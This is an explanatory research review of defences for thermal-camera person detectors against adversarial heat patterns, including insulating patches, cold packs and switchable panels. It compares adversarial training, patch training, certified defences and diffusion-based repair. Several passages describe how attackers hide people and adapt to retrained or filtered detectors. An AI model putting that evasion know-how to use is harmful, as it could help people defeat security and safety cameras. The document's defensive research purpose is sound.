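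A direct test would be to train a detector with the full POD method and then optimise HCB, AIP and Fourier shapes against it. Training would take less than half an hour on a dataset the size of the one Strack and colleagues used, so most of the work would be in the attacks.

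## Does adversarial training on small pixel changes protect against heat patterns?

Adversarial training trains a detector on optimised changes, whereas POD uses patches that nobody has optimised. Researchers usually use pixel-bounded perturbations, which can change every pixel but only by a few shades of grey. Training on these gives some protection against heat patterns, but in the main infrared test an insulating patch hid about two thirds of the people from the best-defended detector.

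### Attacking a detector's two tasks

A detector can name an object wrongly or put its box in the wrong place, and it has a separate loss for each kind of error. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, adapted adversarial training to this. In the notation of *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), slightly simplified, the two attacks on an image x are

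A_cls(x) = argmax over x̄ ∈ S of L_cls(x̄)

A_loc(x) = argmax over x̄ ∈ S of L_loc(x̄)

L_cls is the classification loss and L_loc is the localisation loss. S contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. Zhang and Wang set ε to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, usually written 8/255. In the street scene used earlier, where the grey scale spans 20 °C, 8 levels correspond to about 0.6 °C.

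The two tasks share most of the network, so an attack on one loss also harms the other task. The most harmful changes differ, however, and attacking the sum of the two losses gave a less robust detector. Zhang and Wang's method, MTD (for multi-task domain), computes the two attacks separately and trains on whichever raises the total loss more. They tested it with SSD, a single-pass detector, on PASCAL VOC, a set of colour photographs with 20 classes of object:

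| Training | Clean mAP | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Attack on the summed losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Changing each pixel by only two levels cut the standard detector's mAP to about 4. MTD prevents that drop but lowers clean mAP by 24 points.

Clean accuracy drops similarly on thermal images. When Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv8 with MTD, its clean mAP fell from 81.6 to 65.8 on M3FD, from 68.7 to 45.1 on FLIR and from 74.9 to 51.5 on KAIST.

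### How KGAT uses the order of grey values

Zhao and colleagues developed knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT) to improve robustness with less loss of clean accuracy. They posted it in March 2026 and published it in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* that May.

The idea is that the grey values of cars and people change with the weather, but one class often stays brighter than the other. For each training image, the software averages the grey values inside the labelled boxes of each class and ranks the classes by brightness, counting the background as a class. It then does the same with the detector's predicted boxes. A badly placed box includes a lot of background, which moves the average for its class towards the background's and can change the ranking.

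The Spearman rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of classes in the image, and dₖ is the difference between the two ranks of class k. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With four classes, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Some orders are more dependable than others. A running car is usually brighter than the road, for instance, but a person and a parked car may change places. KGAT measures the stability of each pair by

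φ = |1 − 2Φ(−(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean grey values of the two classes, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations across images, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the means are 160 and 120 and both standard deviations are 20. The gap of 40 is then 1.41 times the combined spread of 28.3, and φ is about 0.84. The first class is brighter in 92% of images and darker in 8%, and φ is the difference between those shares. If the gap shrinks to 10, the shares become 64% and 36%, and φ falls to about 0.28.

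The formula assumes that the two classes vary independently, which is doubtful, since sunshine warms both and the camera rescales them together. This matters little in practice because Zhao and colleagues estimate φ by counting how often each order occurs in the training images.

A detector can't learn from ρ directly, because a small change in the boxes usually leaves the ranking as it was and gives the optimiser no direction to follow. KGAT instead multiplies each image's ordinary detection loss by two weights:

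w_ρ = 1 − ln(βρ + 1), with β = 0.5

w_S = (0.95 + 0.1S)^γ, with γ = 1.1

S is the average of φ over all pairs of classes in the image. The first weight is 0.59 when the rankings agree completely and 1.69 when they are reversed, so an image with reversed rankings counts almost three times as much as one whose rankings agree. The second weight varies much less, from about 0.95 to 1.06. An image with only the stable pair from the example would have a weight of 1.04, and one with only the unstable pair would have a weight of 0.98.

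KGAT changes how much the detector learns from each image, but still trains it on the same small pixel changes. It doesn't compare grey values once the detector is in use, so it can't flag a person who looks too cold.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the first weight improves the expected agreement between the rankings. However, the proof assumes a large part of its conclusion, that weighted training helps most with the classes that stand out most from the background. It also concerns the order of the classes, not resistance to attack, so the case for KGAT depends on the experiments.

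### Results against small pixel changes

KGAT can be added to other forms of adversarial training. The strongest combination for YOLOv8 builds on SALC, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Robust Object Detection via Selective Adversarial Learning With Constraints*. SALC also trains on attacks that combine the two losses, and it modifies the network. These are the results for YOLOv8 on M3FD, scored by mAP at the half-overlap threshold (mAP50):

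| Training | Clean | MTD attack | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.6 | 11.8 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| MTD | 65.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| SALC | 71.2 | 61.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| SALC with KGAT | 73.9 | 69.9 | 52.4 | 60.7 |

The detector with KGAT keeps almost all of its clean accuracy against the MTD attack. This attack changes each pixel by up to 8 levels in ten steps and resembles the attacks used in training.

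Zhao and colleagues say that KGAT improves clean accuracy over other adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is still 5.1 points below that of standard training on FLIR and 7.7 points below on KAIST. The KGAT detector also finds fewer objects in blurred images than the standard detector does, and blur from a moving camera is far more common than an attack.

The loss on clean images depends partly on how much overlap is required. If the overlap between the predicted and true boxes must be 75% of their combined area instead of half, the detector with KGAT scores 57.5 on clean images and the standard one 56.3. The boxes that the KGAT detector does find seem to fit more tightly. But the half-overlap score is more relevant for an operator who mainly needs to know that somebody is there.

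In one case, Zhao and colleagues avoided the drop in clean accuracy, when they applied KGAT to RobustDet, the SSD-based design from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*. Its clean mAP on M3FD was 71.6, slightly above the 71.3 of standard training, but its mAP under the MTD attack was only 37.6.

The method as a whole seems to help, since results improved with four detectors and three datasets. It is less certain how much each part contributes. Adding the second weight raised YOLOv8's mAP from 68.1 to 69.9 under attack and from 72.0 to 73.9 on clean images, although that weight changes an image's importance by at most about 12%. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced mAP under attack by 3.4 points. Such large effects from small adjustments suggest that chance differences between training runs account for a few points. Even the worst setting of β scored 65.7, compared with 61.3 for SALC.

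The method also depends on correct labels, because it averages grey values inside labelled boxes. When the researchers shifted and resized the boxes by up to 30%, mAP under attack fell by about 11 points with KGAT and 12 with SALC alone, so KGAT is no more sensitive to box errors than SALC.

KGAT helps less when there are few classes to compare. Under the MTD attack, it improved on SALC by 8.6 points on M3FD, which has six classes, and by 6.1 on KAIST, which mostly shows pedestrians. With one class and a background, ρ can only be 1 or −1. φ also has only one value, so the second weight is the same for every image and can't make reliable images count for more. Heat patterns aimed at people are most likely to be used against this kind of detector.

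### An insulating patch still hides most people

The most important test for heat patterns used AIP, the single insulating patch. Xingxing Wei was lead author of the AIP study and a senior author of the KGAT study, so the defenders knew the attack well.

Zhao and colleagues attacked FLIR images in which YOLOv8 had found a pedestrian with high confidence, so AP before the attack was 100%. With SALC and KGAT together, AIP still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.63%, and AP fell to 35.61%. SALC alone did worse, with an ASR of 71.39% and an AP of 25.62%, so adding KGAT let the detector find about six more people in every hundred.

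Adversarial training on small pixel changes protected much less against the AIP patch than against the MTD attack. In the main FLIR test, it kept 52.9 of 63.6 points of clean mAP under MTD, or about five sixths. It kept only about a third under AIP in a separate test. The two tests used different images and classes, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In the original AIP study, Wei and colleagues had already tried three defences with YOLOv3, again on stored FLIR images:

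| Defence | Detector | ASR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | 93.6% | 12.05% |
| Smoothing | YOLOv3 | 85.6% | – |
| Random noise | YOLOv3 | 78.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | YOLOv3 | 64.6% | – |
| SALC | YOLOv8 | 71.39% | 25.62% |
| SALC with KGAT | YOLOv8 | 65.63% | 35.61% |

Smoothing has little effect on AIP, as with the car stickers, because the patch is one even shade. The noise defence comes from research on black-box attackers, who repeatedly query a detector and look for small changes in its score. AIP uses the detector's gradients and doesn't need those queries, so the noise defence wasn't a demanding test of the patch.

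Adversarial training worked best of the three defences tested. Wei and colleagues cite an early version of the method designed for small pixel changes, but they don't report the bound they used or the effect on clean accuracy. Strack and colleagues criticise these tests for including no defence designed for patches. An attack's inventors also have little reason to tune the defences they try against it.

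The two groups of results can't be ranked because YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 differ in many ways. But in both studies, the best pixel-bounded training left the ASR near 65%, even though KGAT is far more elaborate than the method Wei and colleagues used. Adversarial training helped even less against the car stickers.

### Why a small bound does not cover a large local change

In the street scene from earlier, insulation that makes a person's chest look like the background changes the chest pixels by about 166 grey levels, 20 times the bound of 8. Even AdvDyn's switchable panels, which alter the apparent temperature by only 2 to 3 °C, would change them by about 25 to 38 levels.

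A patch differs from small pixel changes because it concentrates large changes in one area, even though its total change can be smaller. Suppose a person fills 120 by 40 pixels and a patch covers 15% of that area. The patch changes 720 pixels by 166 levels each, for a total of about 120,000 levels. An attacker who can change every pixel of a 416 by 416 image by 8 levels can make a total change of 1.4 million levels. Training against these small changes teaches the network not to react to faint texture spread over the image. It doesn't train the network to handle a strong dark edge across a body, and the network can't simply ignore strong edges because it uses them to detect real people. Yong and colleagues likewise argue that an infrared attack works mainly through the shape of the heat-blocking material.

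KGAT relies on the order of grey values, which is also safer under small changes than under a patch. If no pixel moves by more than 8 levels, the average for a class can't either, so two classes more than 16 levels apart must keep their order. The patch in the example would lower the person's average by about 25 levels, enough to reverse the unstable pair with a gap of 10 but not the stable pair with a gap of 40. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the order holds only while the disturbance is smaller than the gap, and they list hot objects covering a large area and extreme ambient temperatures among the cases where KGAT works less well.

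A defender can't solve the problem just by raising the bound to 166, because the attack used in training could then erase a person completely or add one where nobody stands, leaving the detector nothing to learn from. *PBCAT*, the study of visible-light detectors, reports a milder version of this problem. Doubling the side length of the patches used in training lowered AP against AdvPatch from 78.3% to 63.4%. The paper suggests that large unrestricted changes destroy too much information about the object.

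### Small changes can still help alongside patches

*PBCAT* also provides the best comparison of pixel-bounded training with training on patches. Its researchers trained Faster R-CNN in several ways and optimised each attack again for the defended detector. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes:

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
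| Small changes (MTD) | 54.6% | 1.4% | 34.5% |
| Small changes (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Patches and small changes | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The figures are average precision (AP) for detecting people. AdvOD, a more recent form of adversarial training on small pixel changes, starts from a network already trained to resist attacks.

Training on small pixel changes alone raised AP against AdvPatch by 17 to 19 points, more than most of the defences designed for patches achieved in the same test. Surprisingly, training on optimised patches alone gave no benefit, which is evidence against the view that a defender need only train on something that looks like the attack. The researchers argue that training on patches alone makes the detector overfit to them, and that faint changes over the whole image prevent this.

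The combined method places a square patch at random inside an object's box and divides it into 64 parts. It keeps the half of these parts that most influence the loss and changes their pixels by up to 64 levels. It also changes pixels across the whole image by up to 4 levels. Choosing parts by influence matters a great deal, since AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2% when the researchers chose them at random.

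However, a developer can't count on pixel-bounded training to help every detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer, AdvOD raised AP against AdvPatch from 2.4% to 23.5%. With FCOS, a single-pass detector, it made the detector easier to fool, lowering AP from 53.9% to 29.9%. The combined method reached 56.3% with DN-DETR and 58.0% with FCOS.

All these tests used visible light, where a patch can contain fine coloured texture. The faint changes may matter less against a uniform cold patch, which has no texture. A limit of 64 levels is also well below the 166 that insulation can produce, so a thermal version of the method would need stronger patches.

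### Does POD do better than KGAT?

POD's AP against AIP is far higher than that of SALC with KGAT, but the tests had little in common besides the attack:

| | POD | SALC with KGAT |
|---|---|---|
| AP under AIP | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| AP before the attack | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Detector | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
| Training images | 1,169 from FLIR | 7,873 from FLIR |
| Test images | 97 crops from CVC-14, one person each | FLIR street images |
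| Choice of test images | Random | High-confidence detections only |
| Changes used in training | Random squares | At most 8 levels per pixel |

POD had less damage to repair because the attack in its test was much weaker. That attack left a standard YOLOv5 with an AP of 0.50, whereas Wei and colleagues brought a standard YOLOv3 down to 0.12. The patches in POD's test were also probably made for an ordinary detector and not optimised again. Zhao and colleagues say they followed the AIP procedure, which optimises each patch against the detector under test, so KGAT was probably tested against the harder attack.

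Other differences put POD at a disadvantage. Strack and colleagues trained it on FLIR and tested it on images from another dataset. They also chose the people at random, while Zhao and colleagues kept only people their detector had found easily.

POD's score is less impressive because detectors trained on AdvPatch, whose fine texture looks nothing like insulation, had an AP of 0.91 to 0.94 against AIP in the same test. Almost any training with large patches therefore seems to have been enough, so it is still unclear whether the detectors learned to resist AIP or old patches stop working after retraining.

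Some of the 55-point gap therefore comes from differences between the tests, and measuring how much would require running both defences on the same detector and images. Still, there is good reason to expect POD to do better against a patch like AIP, because its training images, unlike KGAT's, contain dark, sharp-edged shapes on people. POD also reduces clean accuracy less and takes less time to train. On the CVC-14 crops, clean AP was 0.982 with standard training and 0.981 with POD, while KGAT lowered YOLOv8's clean mAP by between 5 and 8 points. Training with SALC and KGAT on M3FD took about nine hours, though with a larger detector and more images, compared with less than half an hour for POD.

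Training with random patches is therefore the better first step for a developer worried about heat patterns. Pixel-bounded training makes more sense for someone who also fears tampering with the image file or the video link, where an attacker could change every pixel by a few levels. A developer could also combine the two, since KGAT only reweights the detection loss and could be used on images that contain POD's patches. However, Zhao and colleagues trained with KGAT only on pixel-bounded attacks.

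## What happens when the attacker adapts to a detector trained on heat patterns?

A developer can also train a detector on heat patterns instead of small pixel changes. Several groups have tried this against attacks they had invented. In tests where the attacker searched for new patterns after YOLOv3 had been retrained, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 49–100% to 15–43%. All these tests were digital. The searches were also short, so an attacker who searched for longer would probably succeed more often.

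### Why the attack has to be repeated

As the POD results suggested, retraining alone can weaken an old pattern, so a test of real robustness needs a newly optimised one.

Some attackers can adapt cheaply. The hot and cold packs for AdvIB cost less than $5, and the wearer can move them. Chen and colleagues can switch AdvDyn's 24 panels individually, so with two states per panel, the device can already show about 16.8 million patterns without new material. But Zhu and colleagues say that their "QR code" clothing took seven people 15 days to make, which would discourage anyone from starting again after each update to the detector.

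### What a fair test needs

The new attack should have the same physical limits as the old one, including patch size, number of pieces and available shades. Size can change the result a great deal. When Hu and colleagues widened UPPA's pattern of cold patches from a quarter to a third of the person's height, with a slightly finer grid, its attack success rate against an undefended YOLOv3 rose from 62.42% to 78.34%.

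Testers also need to state the query budget for a black-box attack, because a failed attack may only mean that the search stopped too soon. Ideally, they continue until more queries no longer improve the attack.

Tests should include random patches both before and after retraining. If random patches hide almost as many people from the retrained detector as optimised patches do, the remaining failures occur mostly because the patches cover part of the person, and more training on partly hidden people might fix them.

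Clean accuracy matters because ASR usually counts only people whom the detector finds before the attack. The share of all people found under attack is

recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − ASR)

Suppose a set of images contains 100 people. Without the attack, the original detector finds 90 of them. The attack hides 45 of those, for an ASR of 50%. The retrained detector finds only 50 without the attack, and the attack hides 10, for an ASR of 20%. Under attack, the retrained detector finds 40 people and the original finds 45, even though the retrained detector has the lower ASR.

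A retrained detector can also lower ASR by giving higher scores to everything, including objects it should ignore, such as lampposts. A test should therefore report false alarms at the same threshold, or at least average precision (AP), which partly reflects false alarms.

### Retraining against universal cold patches

Hu and colleagues tested this defence on MFNet, a collection of street images with cluttered backgrounds. They retrained YOLOv3 on five images with UPPA patterns for every clean one. The original pattern's ASR fell from 86.21% to 28.16%. They then reran UPPA's search on the retrained detector, and the new pattern had an ASR of 36.89%.

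By adapting, the attacker therefore recovered about nine of the 58 points it had lost. No other study of training on heat patterns reports results for both an old and a new pattern, so this is the best available estimate of how much a test with an old pattern overstates the defence's effectiveness. The estimate is rough because the test seems to have been small. The percentages fit a test in which the retrained detector found 103 people before the attack, and the old pattern then hid 29 of them and the new one 38.

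Hu and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after retraining, but the percentages allow a rough inference. The original detector's ASR is consistent with 87 people detected before the attack. If both detectors were tested on the same images, the retrained one detected 16 more people than the original before the attack, and 65 rather than 12 under attack. This suggests that retraining didn't reduce clean recall, but these numbers don't measure false alarms.

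Hu and colleagues trained their original detectors on FLIR images. If they retrained YOLOv3 on MFNet images, some of the improvement may have come from learning that dataset's scenes rather than from exposure to the attack. Retraining on clean MFNet images alone would show how much the scenes contributed. The paper also doesn't say whether the retraining images were separate from the test images.

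The 36.89% attack success rate (ASR) that remained after retraining is hard to interpret because it was measured on MFNet, the dataset where undefended YOLOv3 was most vulnerable. On the other four datasets, UPPA's ASR against the undefended detector ranged from 35.66% to 62.42%, so the retrained detector on MFNet was about as vulnerable as an undefended one on M3FD.

The test also covers only one kind of attack. The detector was retrained on dark, curved patches, but an attacker might switch to hot packs or an insulating coat. The researchers did not test the defence physically either, although they already had 232 images of people wearing the old pattern and only needed to rearrange the cold patches in a raincoat to test a new one.

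### What the other attack papers found

*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvIG, which hides people with cold patches arranged as two lines, a triangle or an ellipse. The AdvIG and AdvIB researchers retrained YOLOv3 on random shapes instead of optimised ones. Both groups report how many queries the attack needed afterwards, which implies they ran a new search on the retrained detector. Zhu and colleagues retrained YOLOv9 against their 3D-modelled coat but tested it only with the old pattern.

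| Attack | Images added in training (attacked : clean) | Pattern in the test | ASR before | ASR after | Clean AP before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPPA | UPPA patterns (5:1) | Old | 86.21% | 28.16% | Not given |
| UPPA | UPPA patterns (5:1) | New | 86.21% | 36.89% | Not given |
| AdvIB | Random blocks (ratio not given) | New | 49.2% | 14.9% | 90.7%, 95.4% |
| AdvIG, lines | Random shapes (3:1) | New | 93.1% | 21.1% | 90.7%, 90.0% |
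| AdvIG, triangle | Random shapes (3:1) | New | 86.8% | 24.0% | 90.7%, 90.0% |
| AdvIG, ellipse | Random shapes (3:1) | New | 100% | 43.4% | 90.7%, 90.0% |
| 3D-modelled coat | Random patches (1:9) | Old | 86.38% | 77.20% | Not given |
| 3D-modelled coat | Optimised patches (1:9) | Old | 86.38% | 75.10% | Not given |

The most encouraging result is for AdvIB, where retraining on random blocks raised AP under attack from 39.8% to 80.7% and also raised clean AP. Random blocks had harmed the original detector almost as much as optimised ones, so training on them was well suited to this attack. Hu and colleagues don't report how the retrained detector handled random blocks, so it is unclear whether it still missed some people because of how the blocks were arranged or just because the blocks covered them.

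The ellipse result probably comes more from covering the body than from optimising the ellipse. Against the original detector, AdvIG needed an average of only 2.6 queries to hide a person with an ellipse, so almost any ellipse it tried must have worked. The optimiser can set both axis lengths, and a large ellipse may cover much of the body. After retraining, the average rose to 293 queries, but the attack still hid 43.4% of people. Tiliwalidi and colleagues did not test random ellipses as a control.

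They also trained and tested the detector on the same three shapes. Leaving ellipses out of training and then attacking with them would have shown whether the detector could handle unfamiliar shapes.

### How many attacked images should training include?

The defence did worst against the 3D-modelled coat, even though the attacker hadn't adapted. Only 10% of the training images contained patches. Zhu and colleagues say they kept the share low because raising it to 20% or 30% lowered AP on clean images by more than 10%.

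That conflicts with the AdvIG result, where three quarters of the images contained shapes and clean AP fell by only 0.7 points. The detectors differed, but the test images may matter more. Tiliwalidi and colleagues kept only people taller than 120 pixels, which left 301 test images. Zhu and colleagues used 3,068 FLIR test images without that filter, so many of the people in them are probably smaller. Training on large people with patches could make a detector worse at finding small ones, and a test with only large people would not reveal this. Scoring one retrained detector on both sets would show whether the test images explain the conflict.

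The light training also seems to have changed YOLOv9 very little. The same coat pattern had an ASR of only 50–58% against three other versions of YOLO, none of which had trained on it. Switching to one of those versions would therefore have protected more people from the old pattern than retraining did.

Training on optimised patches lowered the coat's attack success rate by 11.28 points, compared with 9.18 for random ones. Yong and colleagues also had better results with optimised shapes. Adv-POD's results had suggested the opposite, but none of its training used heat patterns. For heat patterns, optimised training images probably help somewhat, though a two-point gain in one test doesn't justify much extra computation.

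### How hard did the attackers try?

The searches against the retrained detectors were small. AdvIB tries 100 arrangements in each of ten rounds, or about 1,000 queries per image. Against the retrained detector, it used an average of 902, so most searches probably ran to the end without hiding the person. AdvIG's average query counts are consistent with a limit of about 500. UPPA compares about 550 designs, and its search outperformed random search by only seven points against an undefended YOLOv3.

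None of these three attacks uses the detector's gradients. An attacker who can copy the detector, for example by buying the product that contains it, could use its gradients to find stronger patterns. Yong and colleagues succeeded this way, but against a detector retrained for only one epoch.

*PBCAT*, the visible-light study described in the previous section, gives a reason for caution. Training on optimised patches alone gave no benefit against attacks that used gradients. Training helped only when it also included small changes across the whole image.

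In the thermal tests, by contrast, training on patches alone seems to work well. This may be because heat patterns are easier to defend against, since the attacker has few shades and shapes to choose from. It may also be because the short black-box searches missed patterns that would still work. To find out, researchers could train a detector thoroughly on heat patterns and then attack it with gradients, under the same limits on size and shade. None of the thermal studies described here has done this.

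### Adapting PBCAT to thermal images

PBCAT's training patches let each pixel become lighter or darker independently. But in a cool scene, insulation can only darken the body, and every covered pixel ends up at roughly the same grey level.

A thermal version could keep PBCAT's division of the patch into 64 parts but make each one either covered or bare. If c is the grey level of the material, xᵢ is the original level of pixel i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that pixel, then covering part j raises the loss by approximately

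Δⱼ ≈ Σᵢ (c − xᵢ) gᵢ, summed over the pixels i in part j

One backward pass gives gᵢ for every pixel, and therefore Δⱼ for every part. Training would cover the parts with the highest Δⱼ. Choosing parts by gradient size alone, ignoring sign, would include some where darkening the image helps the detector.

The formula assumes small changes, so it is unreliable for changes as large as those insulation can cause. The software could cover a few parts at a time and recompute the gradients, but this would take more computation. It would also need to vary c, because hot packs, cold packs and insulation have different shades and the weather changes them. It would have to spread the parts over the whole body to prepare for patterned clothing.

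The small changes over the whole image could stay as they are. The thermal defences described so far use either patches (POD) or small changes (KGAT), but not both, so the combination that worked best in visible light remains untested on heat patterns.

### Can a defender guarantee robustness?

An adaptive test can only show that one attacker failed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given person, however the attacker adapts.

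One approach is to run the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different strip blanked out, and keep any person found in any copy. If a strip covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect that copy's result. A person is certified if the detector finds them with the strip in every position that might be needed to cover a patch.

In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, horizontal strips 40 pixels tall, placed every 14 pixels, will always include one that completely covers a patch up to 27 pixels tall. This requires 28 copies of the image, each with one strip covered, so the detector has to run 28 times per image, and each copy can add false alarms. The detector must also recognise people who are partly hidden, since a strip can cover a third of a person 120 pixels tall. Training on random patches could help with this.

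Heat patterns make such guarantees difficult. The digital Fourier shapes of Yong and colleagues cover only about 12% of the person's box on average, but they can span up to 60% of its height. On the same person that could be 72 pixels, and the strips would have to be 85 pixels tall, leaving less than a third of the body visible. The 3D-modelled coat is harder to defend against because its 36 patches are spread around the torso, so any strip that covered all the visible ones would hide most of the wearer. The guarantee does not cover a hot lamp, because the lamp changes the grey levels of the whole image.

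No thermal study described here has tested a certified defence. A first experiment could place a single insulating patch on each person, use people close enough to the camera to appear large in the image, and measure how many of them the method certifies and how many false alarms it adds.

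## Can the pattern be found and removed before detection?

A defender can also leave the detector unchanged and clean each image before detection. This suits an operator who bought a detector and can't retrain it. Simple filters process the whole image the same way, while repair methods are designed to locate the pattern and replace only that area. Both work on the finished image, whereas the repairs for hot lamps happen inside the camera.

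### Why simple filters leave a cold patch in place

Most filters suit faint noise. Suppose an attacker makes alternate pixels 8 levels too bright and 8 too dark. Another uses an even insulating patch, 24 pixels square and 166 levels darker than the body. Three common filters treat them very differently:

- **Smoothing** replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels cuts the noise from 8 levels to about 0.9. It leaves 84% of the patch's pixels exactly as they were, because all their neighbours are equally dark.
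- **Bit reduction** allows fewer shades of grey. With 8 shades instead of 256, each step covers about 32 levels. Most of the noise disappears, but the patch still differs from the body by about five steps.
- **JPEG compression** stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as an average plus finer and finer ripples, and discards mainly the finest. An even patch is nearly all average.

Total variation minimisation has more effect on a patch. In its usual form, it replaces the image x with the image z that minimises

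Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ TV(z)

where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength. For an even region with perimeter P and area A, lowering the contrast by d costs Ad² and saves λPd, so the best reduction is d = λP/(2A). Small or ragged regions therefore lose the most contrast. A square patch of 150 pixels loses it more than twice as fast as a person of 50 by 20 pixels, but the person fades too.

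Wei, Kang and colleagues tested these filters alongside their own repair method, DIFFender. They used 128 LLVIP images of pedestrians whom the detector had found with high confidence. The patches covered about 15% of each person. One attack was AIP, the single insulating patch, and the other was UAP, a patch meant to mislead visible-light and infrared detectors at once. These are the shares of people that each detector missed at a threshold of 0.5:

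| Defence | AIP, YOLOv3 | AIP, Faster R-CNN | UAP, YOLOv3 | UAP, Faster R-CNN | No patch, YOLOv3 | No patch, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Masking pixels | 82.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Bit reduction | 82.8% | 82.8% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 85.9% | 62.5% | 74.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
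| Smoothing | 83.6% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 75.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total variation | 73.4% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| DIFFender | 14.8% | 17.2% | 10.2% | 19.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

Against AIP, only total variation minimisation lowered the miss rate by more than four points, and it also made the detector miss some unattacked people. The formula may also explain why the same filter did so little against the car stickers. A sticker seen from a few metres away covers many more pixels, so it has less perimeter relative to its area.

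The filters worked better against UAP. When Yong and colleagues rebuilt that attack, it lowered the detector's confidence only slightly, so a small change to the image may be enough to raise it back above the detection threshold. Their own Fourier shapes resisted blurring and JPEG compression better than earlier attacks.

An attacker who prepares for a simple filter can probably defeat it. In a visible-light test by Wei, Kang and colleagues, patches optimised with the filter applied reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 0.4% when the filter was JPEG compression and 1.2% when it was smoothing.

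### How DIFFender finds a patch and paints over it

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. An older defence adds noise to the whole attacked image, then uses such a model to clean it. Wei, Kang and colleagues found that this fails against patches, because the patch survives a little noise and a lot of noise also changes the rest of the picture.

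At an intermediate amount of noise, however, the cleaned versions of an image agree nearly everywhere except at the patch. The researchers suggest that a patch is so unlike the pictures used in training that the model has no stable way to complete it. DIFFender uses the disagreement to locate the patch:

1. It adds noise to the image, at a ratio of 0.5.
2. It predicts the clean image twice, once guided by a text prompt and once by an empty prompt.
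3. It takes the difference between the predictions and averages it over three repeats.
4. It marks every area where the average exceeds a threshold, then smooths and slightly enlarges the marked area.

Each prediction takes a single step, so it is fast but blurry. The same model then uses the full series of steps to fill in the marked area from its surroundings.

The prompts consist of 16 adjustable vectors rather than ordinary words. The researchers tuned these vectors on eight attacked images to make the mask accurate and the repaired image close to the original, both in its pixels and in a neural network's features.

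Diffusion models learn mostly from visible-light pictures, so the researchers made two changes for infrared. They used ten infrared images to learn an extra prompt vector that stands for "infrared style". They also added two terms to the tuning, one for even temperatures and one for accurate edges. (As printed, the first term also rewards a repaired image for being unlike the original, which is presumably a slip in the formula.)

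These changes mattered most for people without a patch. The original DIFFender made YOLOv3 miss 42.2% of them, while the infrared version made it miss 7.0%. The style vector helped more with repainting the patch than with locating it, perhaps because it stops the model from painting visible-light texture into a thermal image.

Wei, Kang and colleagues also filmed people wearing UAP patches. DIFFender lowered YOLOv3's miss rate from 76.6% to 19.5% when the person faced the camera. At 30 degrees, the attack was weaker and the repair less reliable, with the miss rate falling only from 53.9% to 28.9%. The researchers didn't film AIP, and they give no miss rate for people filmed without a patch.

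The 2025 journal paper describes DIFFender as the first defence against infrared patches, although Strack and colleagues had published POD in 2023.

### The cost to people without a patch

DIFFender missed 7.0% of people in unattacked images, hiding 9 of 128 whom YOLOv3 had found easily. Most people an operator's camera records carry no patch, so these errors accumulate.

Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera and ten of them wear an AIP patch. At the rates in the table, YOLOv3 alone would miss about eight people, all of them attackers. With DIFFender it would miss about 71, including one or two attackers. DIFFender reduces the total number of missed people only if more than about 9% of passers-by wear a patch. An operator may accept that trade, since missing an intruder can matter far more than missing a passer-by in one frame, but it would be unacceptable in a driver-assistance system.

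A simple remedy, which the researchers did not test, is to run the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and keep every person found in either. On these 128 images, this would remove all the misses among unattacked people, because YOLOv3 found every one of them in the originals. It would also keep the false alarms from both images, and nobody has measured how many the cleaned images add.

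### When filling in the patch is not enough

Hu and colleagues report a much less encouraging result for UPPA, their universal pattern of curved cold patches. They used digital watermarking, a repair method that Hayes published in 2018, and gave it the location of the patch. On the MFNet images, Hu and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 66.09%, compared with 86.21% without a defence. (Retraining the detector did considerably better, even after the attacker adapted.)

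Since the method already knew where the patch was, the failure must come from how it filled the patch in. Hu and colleagues argue that a program cannot remove smooth cold blocks from an image as it would a fine artifact. Filling them in may also damage the heat cues that the detector needs, or fail to restore them. They call for repair methods that account for the physics of infrared images.

The explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues don't report a control in which the method fills the same area on people without a patch. If the detector misses many of those people too, a better image generator might solve the problem. If it finds nearly all of them, some trace of the attack must remain after the repair.

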